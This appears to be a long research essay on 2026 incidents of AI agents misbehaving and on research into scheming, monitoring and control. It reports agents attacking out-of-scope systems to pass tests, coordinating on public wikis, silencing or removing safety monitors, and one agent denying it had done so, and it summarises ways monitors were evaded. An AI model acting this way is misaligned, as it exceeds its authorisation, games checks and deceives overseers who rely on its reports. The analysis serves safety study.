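OpenAI and the investigators seem to disagree about whether any of this worked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues say agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, so they don't address the difference. One possible explanation is that the disguise changed what a command appeared to return but left the preparations visible, so anyone reading the whole transcript could still see what had happened.

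Agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both companies, usually when a check blocked their next step. They showed very little interest in deceiving people. In the clearest examples of deception, an agent submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and an agent chose a stolen account because it looked well established. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them did.

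The agents were badly wrong about their overseers. They expected a scorer to read their actions and seemed to assume that it would ignore their written reasoning. No scorer read their actions during the test, and human investigators later read both the actions and the reasoning. To hide, an agent must know what its overseers check, so this mistake is good evidence that these agents were still inside the window. But they could correct such a mistake without becoming more capable. They took their idea of the scorer from a published paper, and future models may read the published reports on this incident.

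### The German wiki

Other OpenAI agents left messages on a group of public German-language wikis. They first tried to edit the wikis on May 11 and succeeded on May 24, according to tbreak's summary of the research that exposed them. Most of the activity was on DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages over six weeks, using 3,700 different names. The agents shared test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions, and discussed attacking the wiki and impersonating its moderators.

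It is not certain what the agents were supposed to be doing. According to Ars Technica, they were probably taking a test of hacking ability. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes a web research test in which the agents had web access that OpenAI believed it controlled.

The agents did a poor job of hiding. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about half of the user names suggested a link with OpenAI, and one was "OpenAIResearcher". But the agents did take some precautions against interference. They discussed using an anonymity network, and when the wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, they made backup copies.

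Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have identified the agents until late August, when researchers including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. They published their findings on September 4. Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites for the same purpose. Many were obscure, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and a hobbyist site about text-editing software.

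*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI already knew about the wiki activity and had kept quiet for weeks. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. This explains why the Hugging Face report left out the wiki, but not why OpenAI didn't publish a separate report on it. According to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*, OpenAI later acknowledged the activity and said the industry lacks clear standards for disclosing misalignment.

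### Agents that switched off their monitors

In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents had weakened the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes both cases but gives no dates for when they happened.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback in a Slack channel, without posting anything in Slack. When the monitor on this work stalled, the agent at first decided that the rule against posting did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent (a helper it had started) agreed and warned against silencing them. Then the main agent reversed itself and ordered the alerts off, and the subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists. The monitor went on recording problems, but nobody received an alert, and the agent told the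 researcher only that it had sent no messages.

In the other, a user asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system from some reference code while keeping the existing tools. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it softened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents then took that as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that required it to be absent. Astra reported that the work was done. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

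Neither case caused any reported damage, and neither received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that triggers an immediate page to the security team. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent started a new deployment with monitoring switched off. Hugging Face noticed the July attack because an intruder was inside its servers, but when an agent switches off monitoring, there is no outside victim to report it.

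### Government websites, Anthropic's models and GPT-6.1 Astra

The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. One incident, on June 18, involved a Medicare portal, and OpenAI told the government about it on September 10.

Other companies have had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Wijk and colleagues write that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and they cite an incident that AISI reported from its own security testing.

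Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### How long it took to find out

Whoever discovers misbehaviour may be able to stop it, but the public and other developers can respond only once it is disclosed. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first described the message boards publicly on August 5, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that also covered the earlier activity in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

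| Case | Act | Who noticed, and when | Disclosure | Act to discovery | Act to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | — | July 30 | — | About 3 months or more |
| Message board inside OpenAI | May 12 | Internal team, about May 26 | August 5 | About 14 days | 85 days |
| German wiki | May 24 | Outside researchers, late August | September 4 | About 3 months | 103 days |
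| Medicare portal | June 18 | — | September 10, to the government | — | 84 days |
| Takeover of Artifactory | June 26 | OpenAI's monitoring tool, June 27 | By August 5 | 1 day | 40 days at most |
| Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 13; OpenAI, July 20 | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 | 2 days at most; 9 days | 5 days; 10 days |
| OpenAI's own cloud systems | July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring tool, July 19 | By August 5 | Same day | 17 days at most |

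The shortest detection lags were on systems that somebody was defending. Hugging Face noticed an intruder on its production servers within two days, and OpenAI's tools detected attacks on its own infrastructure within one. The longest known lag was on a neglected wiki, although the agents there were easier to see than those at Hugging Face, having posted thousands of public messages under names that pointed to OpenAI. The lag therefore mostly depends on who was looking, and is a poor measure of how well an agent can hide.

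Discovery also did not always stop the behaviour. The people who responded on June 27, one day after the takeover, understood roughly what the agents were doing but let the test continue for another week. If the lag ends when someone able to stop the behaviour understands how serious it is, this one lasted at least nine days, until July 5. The wiki's moderator noticed unwanted pages in June but could only delete them. OpenAI could have stopped the agents, so the date it first learned of them matters more than the date outsiders did.

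Disclosure took much longer than discovery in almost every case. OpenAI's staff saw the internal message board about two weeks after it began, and the company described it publicly about ten weeks after that. The exception is Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion within three days of shutting the agents out. As the victim, it had less reason to be embarrassed, and its customers needed to know. OpenAI followed a day after it made the connection, when the attack was already public.

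### Ignorance, carelessness and failed concealment

Most of the 2026 cases contain some of each of these kinds of clumsiness, because many agents took part.

The agents that first built the message board are best described as acting out of ignorance. They used credentials OpenAI had given them for a service they had permission to use. Ignorance also explains part of the Astra case, where two agents read a loosely worded handover as permission, though this was not entirely innocent because Astra had written the handover itself.

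Most of what is known about the Hugging Face and German wiki incidents comes from the agents' carelessness. Many agents at Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and then joined it. The agents on the wiki used a page that anyone could read to plan how to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

The disguised commands and the harmless-looking code change were attempts at concealment that failed, at least against investigators who went looking. Astra's denial also failed, because OpenAI had records that contradicted it, but a user who had only the agent's word would have had little reason to doubt it. Sol's report to the researcher was subtler because it contained nothing false. The agent had sent no messages, as it said, but it left out the part that mattered.

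The October cases are much less serious than the July break-in, but they are more worrying evidence about when AI systems will be able to hide the harm they do. Almost none of the agents in July were trying to fool a human, whereas in October an agent lied to a person who asked it directly about the monitor meant to catch it. This is a single case and doesn't establish a trend.

### Scheming, or just trying to pass

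People disagree about whether these agents were scheming. Fortune (2026) gave the mildest reading of the July break-in, saying that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously.

Carreira may be right about the intentions, but the transcripts contradict the claim that the agents didn't know. Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognised the behaviour as unintended. One wrote that the user had authorised attacks only on the target server. Another noted that the exploit was outside its scope, but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were using the exploit.

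The agents ignored their instructions and pursued a passing score, so OpenAI's term, reward hacking, fits much better than the claim that they followed the instructions too literally. The instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else.

Wanting a good score doesn't explain everything the agents did, because some ruined their own runs to get information for the others. One still had a large budget left when other agents urged it to sacrifice itself, and it eventually agreed, reasoning that its own chances might already be near zero. Agents that cared only about their own scores would probably have left the risky experiments to others, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. OpenAI has a plausible explanation. It trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to settings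 where the tool wasn't available.

Scheming must be both strategic and covert. The July agents acted strategically, and nobody wanted them to do what they did, but they hid their actions mainly from a scoring program. If deceiving a program counts, many of them were scheming in a small way. That should count for something, because an agent that deceives an automated judge to get a good score has the same motive to deceive a human one. But it isn't evidence of a lasting hidden aim, which is what would lead a schemer to wait. The agents also showed some restraint. When one asked the board whether to email a researcher for access to a private dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security).

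OpenAI tested how much the behaviour depended on the set-up. In preliminary experiments, agents running with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products were over 100 times less likely to attack out-of-bounds infrastructure. This suggests that the tendency is fairly shallow but doesn't prove it, because a model with a hidden aim might also behave better when its instructions suggest that somebody cares how it behaves.

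Reward hacking explains the October cases less well, because the agents were doing ordinary engineering work, not taking a test. Reading instructions too literally explains them better, since one agent was told not to post messages and the other was told to copy some reference code. But Astra was also told never to disable the monitor, and the order to copy code doesn't explain the false denial afterwards. OpenAI says, "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior."

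OpenAI is considering two explanations. The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may have a specific tendency to evade it. The company plans to build paired evaluations, rerun the agents many times from the same point, and examine the models' internal activity. A paired evaluation could separate the explanations by giving an agent two versions of the same job, one in which a safety monitor gets in the way and one in which something routine does, such as a usage counter. An agent that removed both equally often would just be careless about what it removes, while one that removed the monitor far more often would have some tendency directed at monitors, even if it never stated that tendency in writing.

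### What went wrong with the talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by a team at AISI, warned against inferring scheming from behaviour too quickly. It compared research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Excitement grew until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's famous sixteen-sign sentence was a string of requests for an orange.

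Summerfield and colleagues blame the collapse of ape-language research on researchers' bias, reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and the lack of a clear theory of what would count as language. They see the same faults in work on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then reported that it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to do so. They mainly conclude that the research up to then could not support strong claims in either direction. They take the risk seriously and think AI systems could in principle scheme.

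Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the 2026 incidents. Nobody told the July agents to succeed at all costs, and their instructions ruled out what they did. The incidents also happened on real systems, not in scenarios that a researcher wrote to provoke bad behaviour.

The warning about biased observers does apply, but here some of the observers were AI agents. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search it and summarise what they found. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The summaries often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript was being read. When one agent submitted a harmful code change under a harmless label, the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators also worried about the opposite error, making the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated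 than they were. Koko the gorilla's trainer, who called herself Koko's mother, was accused of similar over-interpretation.

Terrace also asked whether a more mundane explanation would do. For the July break-in, that explanation is that training rewarded agents for trying everything until a task passed. This accounts well for the probing and for why impossible tasks dominated the board. It is a less convincing explanation of the agents' plans to fake a success for a scorer they had only read about. To make those plans, the agents had to model what the scorer would believe, which is one of the abilities a schemer needs.

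### Counting incidents from public posts

Anecdotes can't show how common scheming is or whether it is increasing. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to measure this from outside the AI companies. They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that combined words for AI systems with words for scheming, and kept only those with an image or a link to a shared chat. They screened the posts, scored each one out of nine for the strength of its evidence, and merged reports of the same event. They counted anything that scored five or more as an incident.

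Researchers identified 698 incidents in more than 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one for every 260 transcripts. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. The researchers found no catastrophic cases, but the harms they found included coding agents that got around safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones.

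The total of 698 covers "scheming-related" incidents, a much broader category than cases of an AI covertly pursuing its own aims. The category includes misalignment without concealment, so an agent that openly disobeys a user can qualify. The ratio of one in 260 does not measure how often AIs misbehave in ordinary use, because it comes from a search for complaints about scheming.

If the growth in discussion measures how much more eager people had become to post about such incidents, it explains a factor of 1.7 in the increase and leaves a rise of about 2.9 times. Models may have been misbehaving more often, or more people may have been giving agents long jobs with access to their files, which would produce more incidents even if the models had not changed. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without a count of how much work agents did each month.

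This method also misses the most serious incidents of 2026. No user was present to post a screenshot when agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test. Each method can catch incidents that the others miss, because company monitors cover a developer's own systems, while the researchers who found the German wiki searched for traces that agents leave on public sites.

### The cases nobody has found

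All of these counts include only the cases people detected. Suppose agents misbehave seriously 1,000 times in a year and people notice half of the cases, for a count of 500. If agents misbehave 2,000 times the next year but hide it better, so that people notice only a tenth, the count falls to 200 even though serious misbehavior has doubled. A rising count is just as ambiguous, because it may only reflect a better search.

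The selection problem also distorts judgements of skill, because the known attempts at concealment are the ones that failed. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed better disguises in the July transcripts. But they point out a large gap between the crude tests they saw and tampering that erases its own traces. They would expect some intermediate attempts if agents had got that far, and they found none.

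This is a good argument, and it would apply to other collections of incidents too. A population of agents that learns to hide by trial and error should leave behind a range of failures, from clumsy to nearly successful. The argument is weaker for the days after July 13, which were outside the period OpenAI set for the inquiry. Agents had gained much greater access to OpenAI's systems by July 19, and the investigators could not rule out that some used it to alter records. The argument would also fail for a model that hid competently on its first attempt.

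Comparing two separate searches for the same kind of incident can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose a developer's monitors find 60 incidents on public websites, outside researchers find 40, and 20 are on both lists. The researchers found a third of the developer's cases, so if the searches are independent, they probably found about a third of all cases. That makes the total about 120, of which both searches missed about 40. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. For AI incidents the estimate will usually be too low, because a well-hidden case is hard for everyone to find. The method also requires developers to publish what they know, which OpenAI did not do with the wiki until others had found it.

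Recent cases may also be undiscovered because detection takes time. The wiki agents began posting in late May, and outsiders identified them about three months later. If other agents started something similar after the first week of July and hid it no better, they could easily still be unknown in early October.

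## What would close the window

As models become more capable, they will get closer to being able to hide serious harm, but overseers can also bring that point closer. They can train away the warning signs they depend on, let a model's reasoning become unreadable, or run more agents than they can watch. They can also see the signs and do too little about them.

### Training until the alarm stops

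Retraining a misbehaving model may remove only the behavior that revealed its misalignment, leaving the developer with a model that is still misaligned but no longer shows it.

The window can partly close even if no model learns to hide. Suppose 30% of training runs produce a misaligned model, and the developer's monitor catches nine in ten of those and never flags an aligned one. If the developer discards every flagged run and starts again until one passes, it ends up with a misaligned model about 4% of the time instead of 30%. That is a big improvement, but the monitor can't catch any of the misaligned models that remain, and a developer that kept its first run would have ended up with an uncatchable one only 3% of the time.

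Training a model directly against the alarm is riskier, because each penalty pushes the model towards whatever avoids the penalty. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2025 on programming tasks in which a model could cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second, weaker model that read the first model's reasoning caught far more cheating than a monitor that saw only its actions. Models that cheat often say so in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack", according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025).

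Baker's team then put the monitor's verdict into the reward, so that the model lost points for thinking about cheating in its written reasoning. With light training, the model cheated less and became more capable. With heavier training, it still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing down its intention, because it could then avoid the penalty and still earn the reward for cheating. This was reward hacking, not scheming, and the model could have learned it without understanding that anyone was watching.

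*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which compares trained behaviour with Aristotle's idea of a settled disposition, cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. They planted a hidden bad behaviour in models, to be set off by a trigger, and tried to remove it with standard safety training. The behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke the behaviour and penalise it, could teach a model to hide it better. Because the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, the experiment is evidence of how hard such behaviour is to remove, not of how often it arises.

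Developers can counter this by keeping at least one alarm out of training and using it only to find faults. If it goes off because the agents faced impossible tasks, the developer can fix the tasks. Korbak and colleagues point out that even this puts mild pressure on models over several training runs, since developers keep the set-ups in which nothing looked wrong. The 3% and 4% in the example above reflect that pressure, which seems worth accepting for the fall from 30%.

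### The anti-scheming study

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI also tried to train models not to take "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used these actions as a stand-in for scheming. They gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini written principles against such actions and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations quite unlike the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

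However, the models often wrote that they might be in an alignment test. When the researchers altered this suspicion, the models acted covertly less often if they suspected a test and more often if they didn't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the fall in covert action came from recognising tests.

Greater suspicion of being tested is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 13% to 0.4%. If that were the only thing the training changed, and o3 always behaved well when it suspected a test, it would have had to suspect one in at least 97% of cases. So the training probably did some real good, though a model can suspect a test without writing that down. The study also didn't test the hardest case, a model that already has a hidden aim and pretends to go along with its training to protect that aim.

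Another of its findings matters more for the window's upper edge. The rate at which the model's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no anti-scheming training. So developers can't avoid the problem by leaving out safety training. Apollo's 2026 figures for Astra are higher still, though the tests were different. More realistic tests are the main countermeasure, and the best kind tried so far is probably replaying real work, as OpenAI did with Astra.

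### Treating the cause

Other researchers work closer to the cause by trying to change what a model learns from misbehaving. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) followed models through training in which some learned to reward hack. When a model began to hack, its scores on tests of wider misalignment got clearly worse, while models that never learned to hack showed no such change.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was an inoculation prompt, an instruction during training that describes hacking as acceptable in that setting. Models trained with one still hacked, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that never hacked. Presumably a model learns something general about itself from hacking only when hacking breaks a rule.

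The second remedy was to plant the same belief directly by training a model on synthetic documents. This did not protect the model from wider misalignment, although it expressed the belief much more often than the original model did, kept to it under hostile questioning and in debate, and described its own hacks more favourably. A developer who checked the treatment by interviewing the model would therefore have concluded that it had worked.

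Inoculation is therefore the more promising counter, but it depends on telling a model that cheating is fine, and the July agents had already learned in training to look for ways around the task. Before relying on inoculation, a developer would want to know whether a model allowed to cheat in one setting will also cheat in others.

### Soares on why deception is hard to train out

In all these cases the training arguably hit the wrong target, but Nate Soares thinks there may be no right one, because he doesn't think deceptiveness is a property that only some of an AI's thoughts have. If deceiving its operators would help an AI reach its goals, he sees that as a fact about the world, and a system that is good at finding and using facts will tend to find it.

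He illustrates this with a story about an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception so thoroughly that it cuts off any thought that looks like the start of deception. People review its instructions when they are unusually long, which delays the work. The AI notices the delays but can't think about the reviewers, because it cuts off such thoughts. So it restates the problem in abstract terms, as a search through a network, as it does with any stubborn problem. Nothing in the abstract version looks like deception. The search finds a way to send instructions that avoids the delay, and this also happens to avoid the review.

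No single step was deceptive, and each was a habit that developers want capable systems to have. Training an AI to avoid obvious deception barely affects its abilities, but training it not to look at problems from new angles would cripple it. Soares sees two ways out. Developers could ensure that deception really wouldn't help the AI, or they could understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless habits start to combine harmfully. He thinks the second needs far more mastery than people who propose simply penalising deception seem to expect.

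If he is right, the window could close abruptly for a model that developers have trained not to deceive. The general habits would develop slowly through honest work and would already be mature when they first combined into a deception.

Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, asked why an AI in this position would use something as exotic as an abstract search when it would probably find more ordinary ways around the block first. Soares thought this was a fair question and had already called the details of the story implausible. Xu also said that people who want honest AIs mostly hope to train them to report their reasoning faithfully, not just to punish lies. Soares answered that shallow training in honest reporting would likewise fail to carry over to more capable systems.

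The argument is hard to test, and in its strongest form it would count against instilling restraint in any general reasoner, including people, who keep some promises even when breaking them would benefit them. But a mild version fits some past cases. The agents that Help Net Security described as talking themselves out of being monitored did so by reinterpreting an instruction, not by deciding to evade anyone. Soares's first way out is also more practical than it sounds. The July agents faced tasks they could not complete, and an honest report of failure would presumably have scored nothing. Cheating would have been less useful if the test had given credit for correctly calling a task impossible.

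### Reasoning that people can no longer read

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. Models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to, and on hard enough tasks they have to. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. For a long chain of reasoning, it has to use the text as working memory, writing down intermediate results and reading them back. The habit of thinking out loud can change easily. The need for it is more durable, but it applies only to tasks that are hard enough, and more tasks become easy as models improve.

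The paper lists several things that could spoil this:

- Heavy reinforcement learning rewards right answers whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning, and earlier models trained in this way sometimes drifted away from legible English.
- Developers might train the reasoning directly, to make it shorter, tidier or less offensive.
- Training the final answers to look good could spill over into the reasoning, because the same network writes both.
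- New designs might reason in internal numbers and never need to put their thoughts into words.

Early measurements were encouraging. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model score the reasoning of leading models for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). The models did well on both, but they had no reason to be evasive, and the paper offers its scores as a complement to tests in which a model tries to hide.

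OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) followed two of the company's large training runs and found that reinforcement learning at that scale did not materially reduce monitorability on average. But on some tasks that need little reasoning, the models wrote less as training went on and became harder to monitor. One would expect the loss to begin there, since models write out their reasoning on such tasks only out of habit. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this weakness as reassuring, but Astra has since largely overcome it.

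Part of the remedy is for developers to accept what OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. For example, they could run a smaller model that reasons at greater length instead of a larger one that reaches the same answers while writing less. This takes more computing power, so a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to skip it. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to publish monitorability scores and consider them in decisions, such as whether to return to an earlier version of a model if the newer one's reasoning is harder to read. OpenAI published Astra's scores, which were worse than its predecessor's, and released Astra anyway. It could reasonably reply that its monitoring also covers actions, but publishing scores won't keep reasoning readable if they never change a decision.

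Korbak and colleagues decided against recommending that companies show users the models' reasoning. Showing it would let more people spot problems, but it would also give companies a reason to train the reasoning to look respectable, which is one way to make it unreliable for monitoring.

### Keeping the graders away

Since its 2025 experiment, OpenAI has had a policy of not letting automated graders score a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported that the company had broken this policy by accident. Graders had seen the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, in some training runs. OpenAI found the error with a new automated scanning system and saw no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

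OpenAI shared an early draft of its report with outsiders, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with it. The affected graders gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning, and OpenAI's monitorability measure stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the accidental grading and got the same result. Redwood estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry caused by the news of the error.

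The remaining worry is that training could teach a model to stop making rare but revealing statements. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected training attempts, and graders that penalize it only in those attempts. The model could learn never to mention the goal while every general measure stayed the same. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts, so the penalty would fall on about one attempt in 67,000. (Redwood's post multiplies the same two figures but gives a result ten times too large.) Leading training runs are so big that even this fraction could be a lot of training. Redwood put the chance that something of this kind had happened at perhaps 3%.

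Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal a harmful act while the model was carrying it out, but people would have lost the early evidence that the model had such a goal. So this error would do more to hide a scheming model that is waiting to act than one that is already acting.

Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale. Redwood reports that graders saw the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood also doubts that direct grading is the main danger, because companies train new models partly on text from old ones. If one model's reasoning becomes less candid, its successors could learn this from its text, and a scanner might find nothing in their training runs.

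### More agents than anyone can watch

A developer may be able to read any one agent's work but not the work of all its agents. Suppose it runs a million agent tasks a day, and ten involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will raise about 1,010 alarms a day, of which 1% are real. At ten minutes each, checking them would occupy about 21 people full time. If the developer raises the monitor's threshold to save staff time, the monitor will miss the subtlest cases first.

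Agents working together are harder to catch, because each may do only a small part of something harmful. But the number of agents was probably not why OpenAI failed to catch them in July. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's technical report, argues that the monitoring OpenAI routinely applies to its products would have caught them.

Speed may matter more than numbers. After the break-in, OpenAI called for safeguards "that operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Its staff now have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, which is short compared with the nearly 13 hours that agents took to spread through Hugging Face's systems. Agents ten times as fast would take about 78 minutes, and staff could use more than a third of that before they had to stop anything. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in September that a more capable group of agents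 might take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. That is one executive's forecast, but such a group would act too fast for people to review.

The usual answer is to have AI systems do the monitoring. That only works if the monitor doesn't cooperate with the system it monitors, which is a concern when both run on the same model. A different or weaker model is safer, and Baker's experiment is some evidence that a weaker model can be an effective monitor when it can read the monitored model's reasoning. Agents could also exploit flaws in the monitoring software. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according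 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

A large group of agents is easier to expose because any member can give the rest away. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of telling a human, the chance that none did would be about 30%. At 1% each, it would be less than one in 100,000. The July agents all kept quiet, and copies of one model are far from independent. Still, the calculation suggests that training agents to report misconduct by other agents, and giving them an official channel to do so, would help and take little effort. Even if agents reported unreliably, a large conspiracy would be hard to keep secret, provided their tendency to report varied somewhat from agent to agent.

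### Alarms explained away

The window is useful only while people respond to what they see in it. After the July break-in, some commentators thought the alarm was overdone. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called OpenAI's handling of it "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts the industry's grandest claims and so also advertises it. The piece said OpenAI had not staged the break-in. Its criticism of OpenAI's tone may be fair, but that is no reason to dismiss the break-in, which the victim announced before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

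Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* took the opposite position. Under its own policy, OpenAI would "halt further development" of a model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The July agents had found and used a zero-day flaw, so Platformer asked whether the policy now applied. OpenAI did not answer but promised a technical report. At about the same time, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether regulation would finally follow.

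### What the companies did

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's later *Path to Astra* announcement said the pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned run restarted on August 28. On August 31, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

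In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. According to the Straits Times, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, barred internet access and resumed training on October 1. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that only a small share of incidents are public.

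That same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower development and more cooperation between companies. Ruwitch and Martínez (2026), in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, reported that the industry's leaders appeared ready to slow down. By November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in tests, but it released the next model soon afterwards.

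### What the government did

In mid-September Senate negotiators were working on a draft law that would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days after that report, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders. Citing the summer's incidents, it asked them to set binding government standards, require independent audits, and leave strong state laws in place.

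On September 29 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: controls on how models behave in training and use, an internal team to test the controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the document as a single page. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the accord has no enforcement mechanism, that Trump called it "morally binding", and that the administration had repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation in favour of self-policing.

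The accord has since become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an investigation of leading AI companies under existing law. These are real steps, but a company would face no penalty for ignoring the accord.

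Voters may have been more alarmed than the administration. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the poll is poor evidence of concern about misaligned agents, because it combined AI and data centres in one question, and voters in the same election passed more than 40 ballot measures against data centres. People often oppose local data centres because of water and electricity bills.

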